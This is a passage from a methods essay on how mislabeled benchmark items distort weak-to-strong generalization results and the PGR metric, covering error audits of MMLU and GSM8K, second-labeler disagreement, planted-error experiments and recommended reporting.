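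Truong and colleagues compared their own method with these revisions on GSM8K and one other benchmark, and their expert found 16 invalid questions that the revisions had missed. Some of these may have correct answer keys, since the count includes questions that were graded wrongly.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports errors in a subset of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Annotators marked the errors in this subset, MMLU-Redux, and looked up a question's original source where they could. They also suggested answers, but the 2024 version did not replace the original ones. A researcher can drop the marked questions and get a fair PGR on the rest, but won't learn how the models handle the dropped questions.

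Automatic cleaning misses too many errors, though it would be cheaper. *Are We Done with MMLU?* reports that errors were difficult to fix automatically even when their type was known. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several automatic warning signs on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had marked as flawed. Each sign caught between two and four of the nine. Such signs can help reviewers decide where to look first, but unflagged questions may still be flawed.

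Correcting the test set also leaves any errors in the ceiling's training labels. A ceiling trained on wrong labels is no longer marked correct for repeating them, so its measured accuracy equals its true accuracy. But that accuracy may be lower than the same model would reach if trained on correct labels. If so, PGR compares the student with a ceiling that is too low, and a value near 1 doesn't mean that the student has reached the model's full ability. To fix this, researchers would have to correct the ceiling's training labels too, which usually means checking many more items.

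### A second labeler as a gauge

Having someone else label the items is a cheaper way to look for errors, but the rate of disagreement isn't the label error rate. On yes/no items, two labelers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If the second labeler's error rate is e₂ and both are wrong on a share s of items, they disagree on

e + e₂ − 2s

Suppose two labelers each mislabel 8% of items. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 14.7% of items, which overstates the error rate e. If they make the same mistake on 6% of items, they disagree on only 4%, half of e. Low disagreement may therefore mean that the labels are good or that both labelers have the same misconceptions.

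Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used this method on customer-support messages. A language model wrote each message to fit a chosen answer, and they kept it only if a blind second reading gave the same answer. A model from another family later disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. Their classifier was wrong on 39.9% of the disputed items and 12.2% of the others, so the disagreements point to difficult or mislabeled items. But they don't show whether a given item is difficult or mislabeled, and the method misses any error that both language models make.

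Methods like Dawid and Skene's, which estimate accuracy from agreement alone, don't remove the uncertainty. The FDA warns that different statistical models may fit the same data equally well and still give very different estimates. It recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions, which is sensible for weak-to-strong experiments too.

### Planting known errors

Researchers can add known errors to a dataset with reliable labels instead of searching for unknown ones. They can then score the same models against both versions to measure how much the errors change PGR.

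1. Choose a task with trustworthy labels, such as one with computed answers, and keep a clean copy of the test labels.
2. Introduce mistakes that follow a human-like pattern into the gold labels, in both the training set and the test set.
3. Train the supervisor and the ceiling on the altered labels, and the student on the supervisor's predictions, as usual.
4. Calculate PGR with the altered test labels and again with the clean ones.
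5. Repeat the experiment with the same number of random errors.

The random errors should barely change the expected PGR between the two sets of test labels. If the patterned errors change it, the researchers can measure j for each model to see which one learned the pattern.

Khan and Misri did part of this by corrupting the training labels of their classifier and leaving the test labels clean. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong answers lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and replacing 20% with the wrong answer that clean models most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and they chose the confusable answers using the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. The result still fits the expectation that consistent errors do more harm than random ones. However, they had no weak supervisor, strong student or human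 labels.

Planting errors takes computing time but very little human labor. Its main weakness is that the planted errors may be easier or harder to learn than real ones.

Some datasets would allow the same test with real human mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' blog task, researchers could have readers guess each blogger's gender, train and score the models on those guesses, and then score the models again on the genders the bloggers reported. ImageNet's original and corrected labels allow a similar comparison, although the corrected ones still contain some errors.

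### What an experiment should report

For medical tests without a definitive reference, the FDA asks researchers to speak of agreement instead of accuracy and to publish the original table of results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, follows the same principle. Its researchers investigated the disagreements and published what they found, but did not use it to recalculate the test's performance. A weak-to-strong experiment scored on human-made labels could similarly report:

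- Who produced the gold labels, under what instructions, and whether the same people labeled the training and test sets.
- The supervisor's, student's and ceiling's agreement with the original labels, as counts as well as percentages, and the PGR calculated from them.
- How often each combination of the three models agreed with the label. There are eight combinations on yes/no items. Publishing the answers to every item would be better still, since others could then rescore the experiment when someone corrects the labels.
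- How reviewers chose the items to check, what they could see while doing so, and how often they agreed before any discussion. The researchers should fix these rules before they see how a correction changes PGR.
- The estimated e and each model's j, with margins of error, and the PGR after a pooled review. Without a review, they can give the range of PGR for several plausible values of e.
- The number of items with no settled answer, and PGR with and without them. The FDA warns that discarding unclear results is likely to bias the estimates, and suggests calculating performance twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative.
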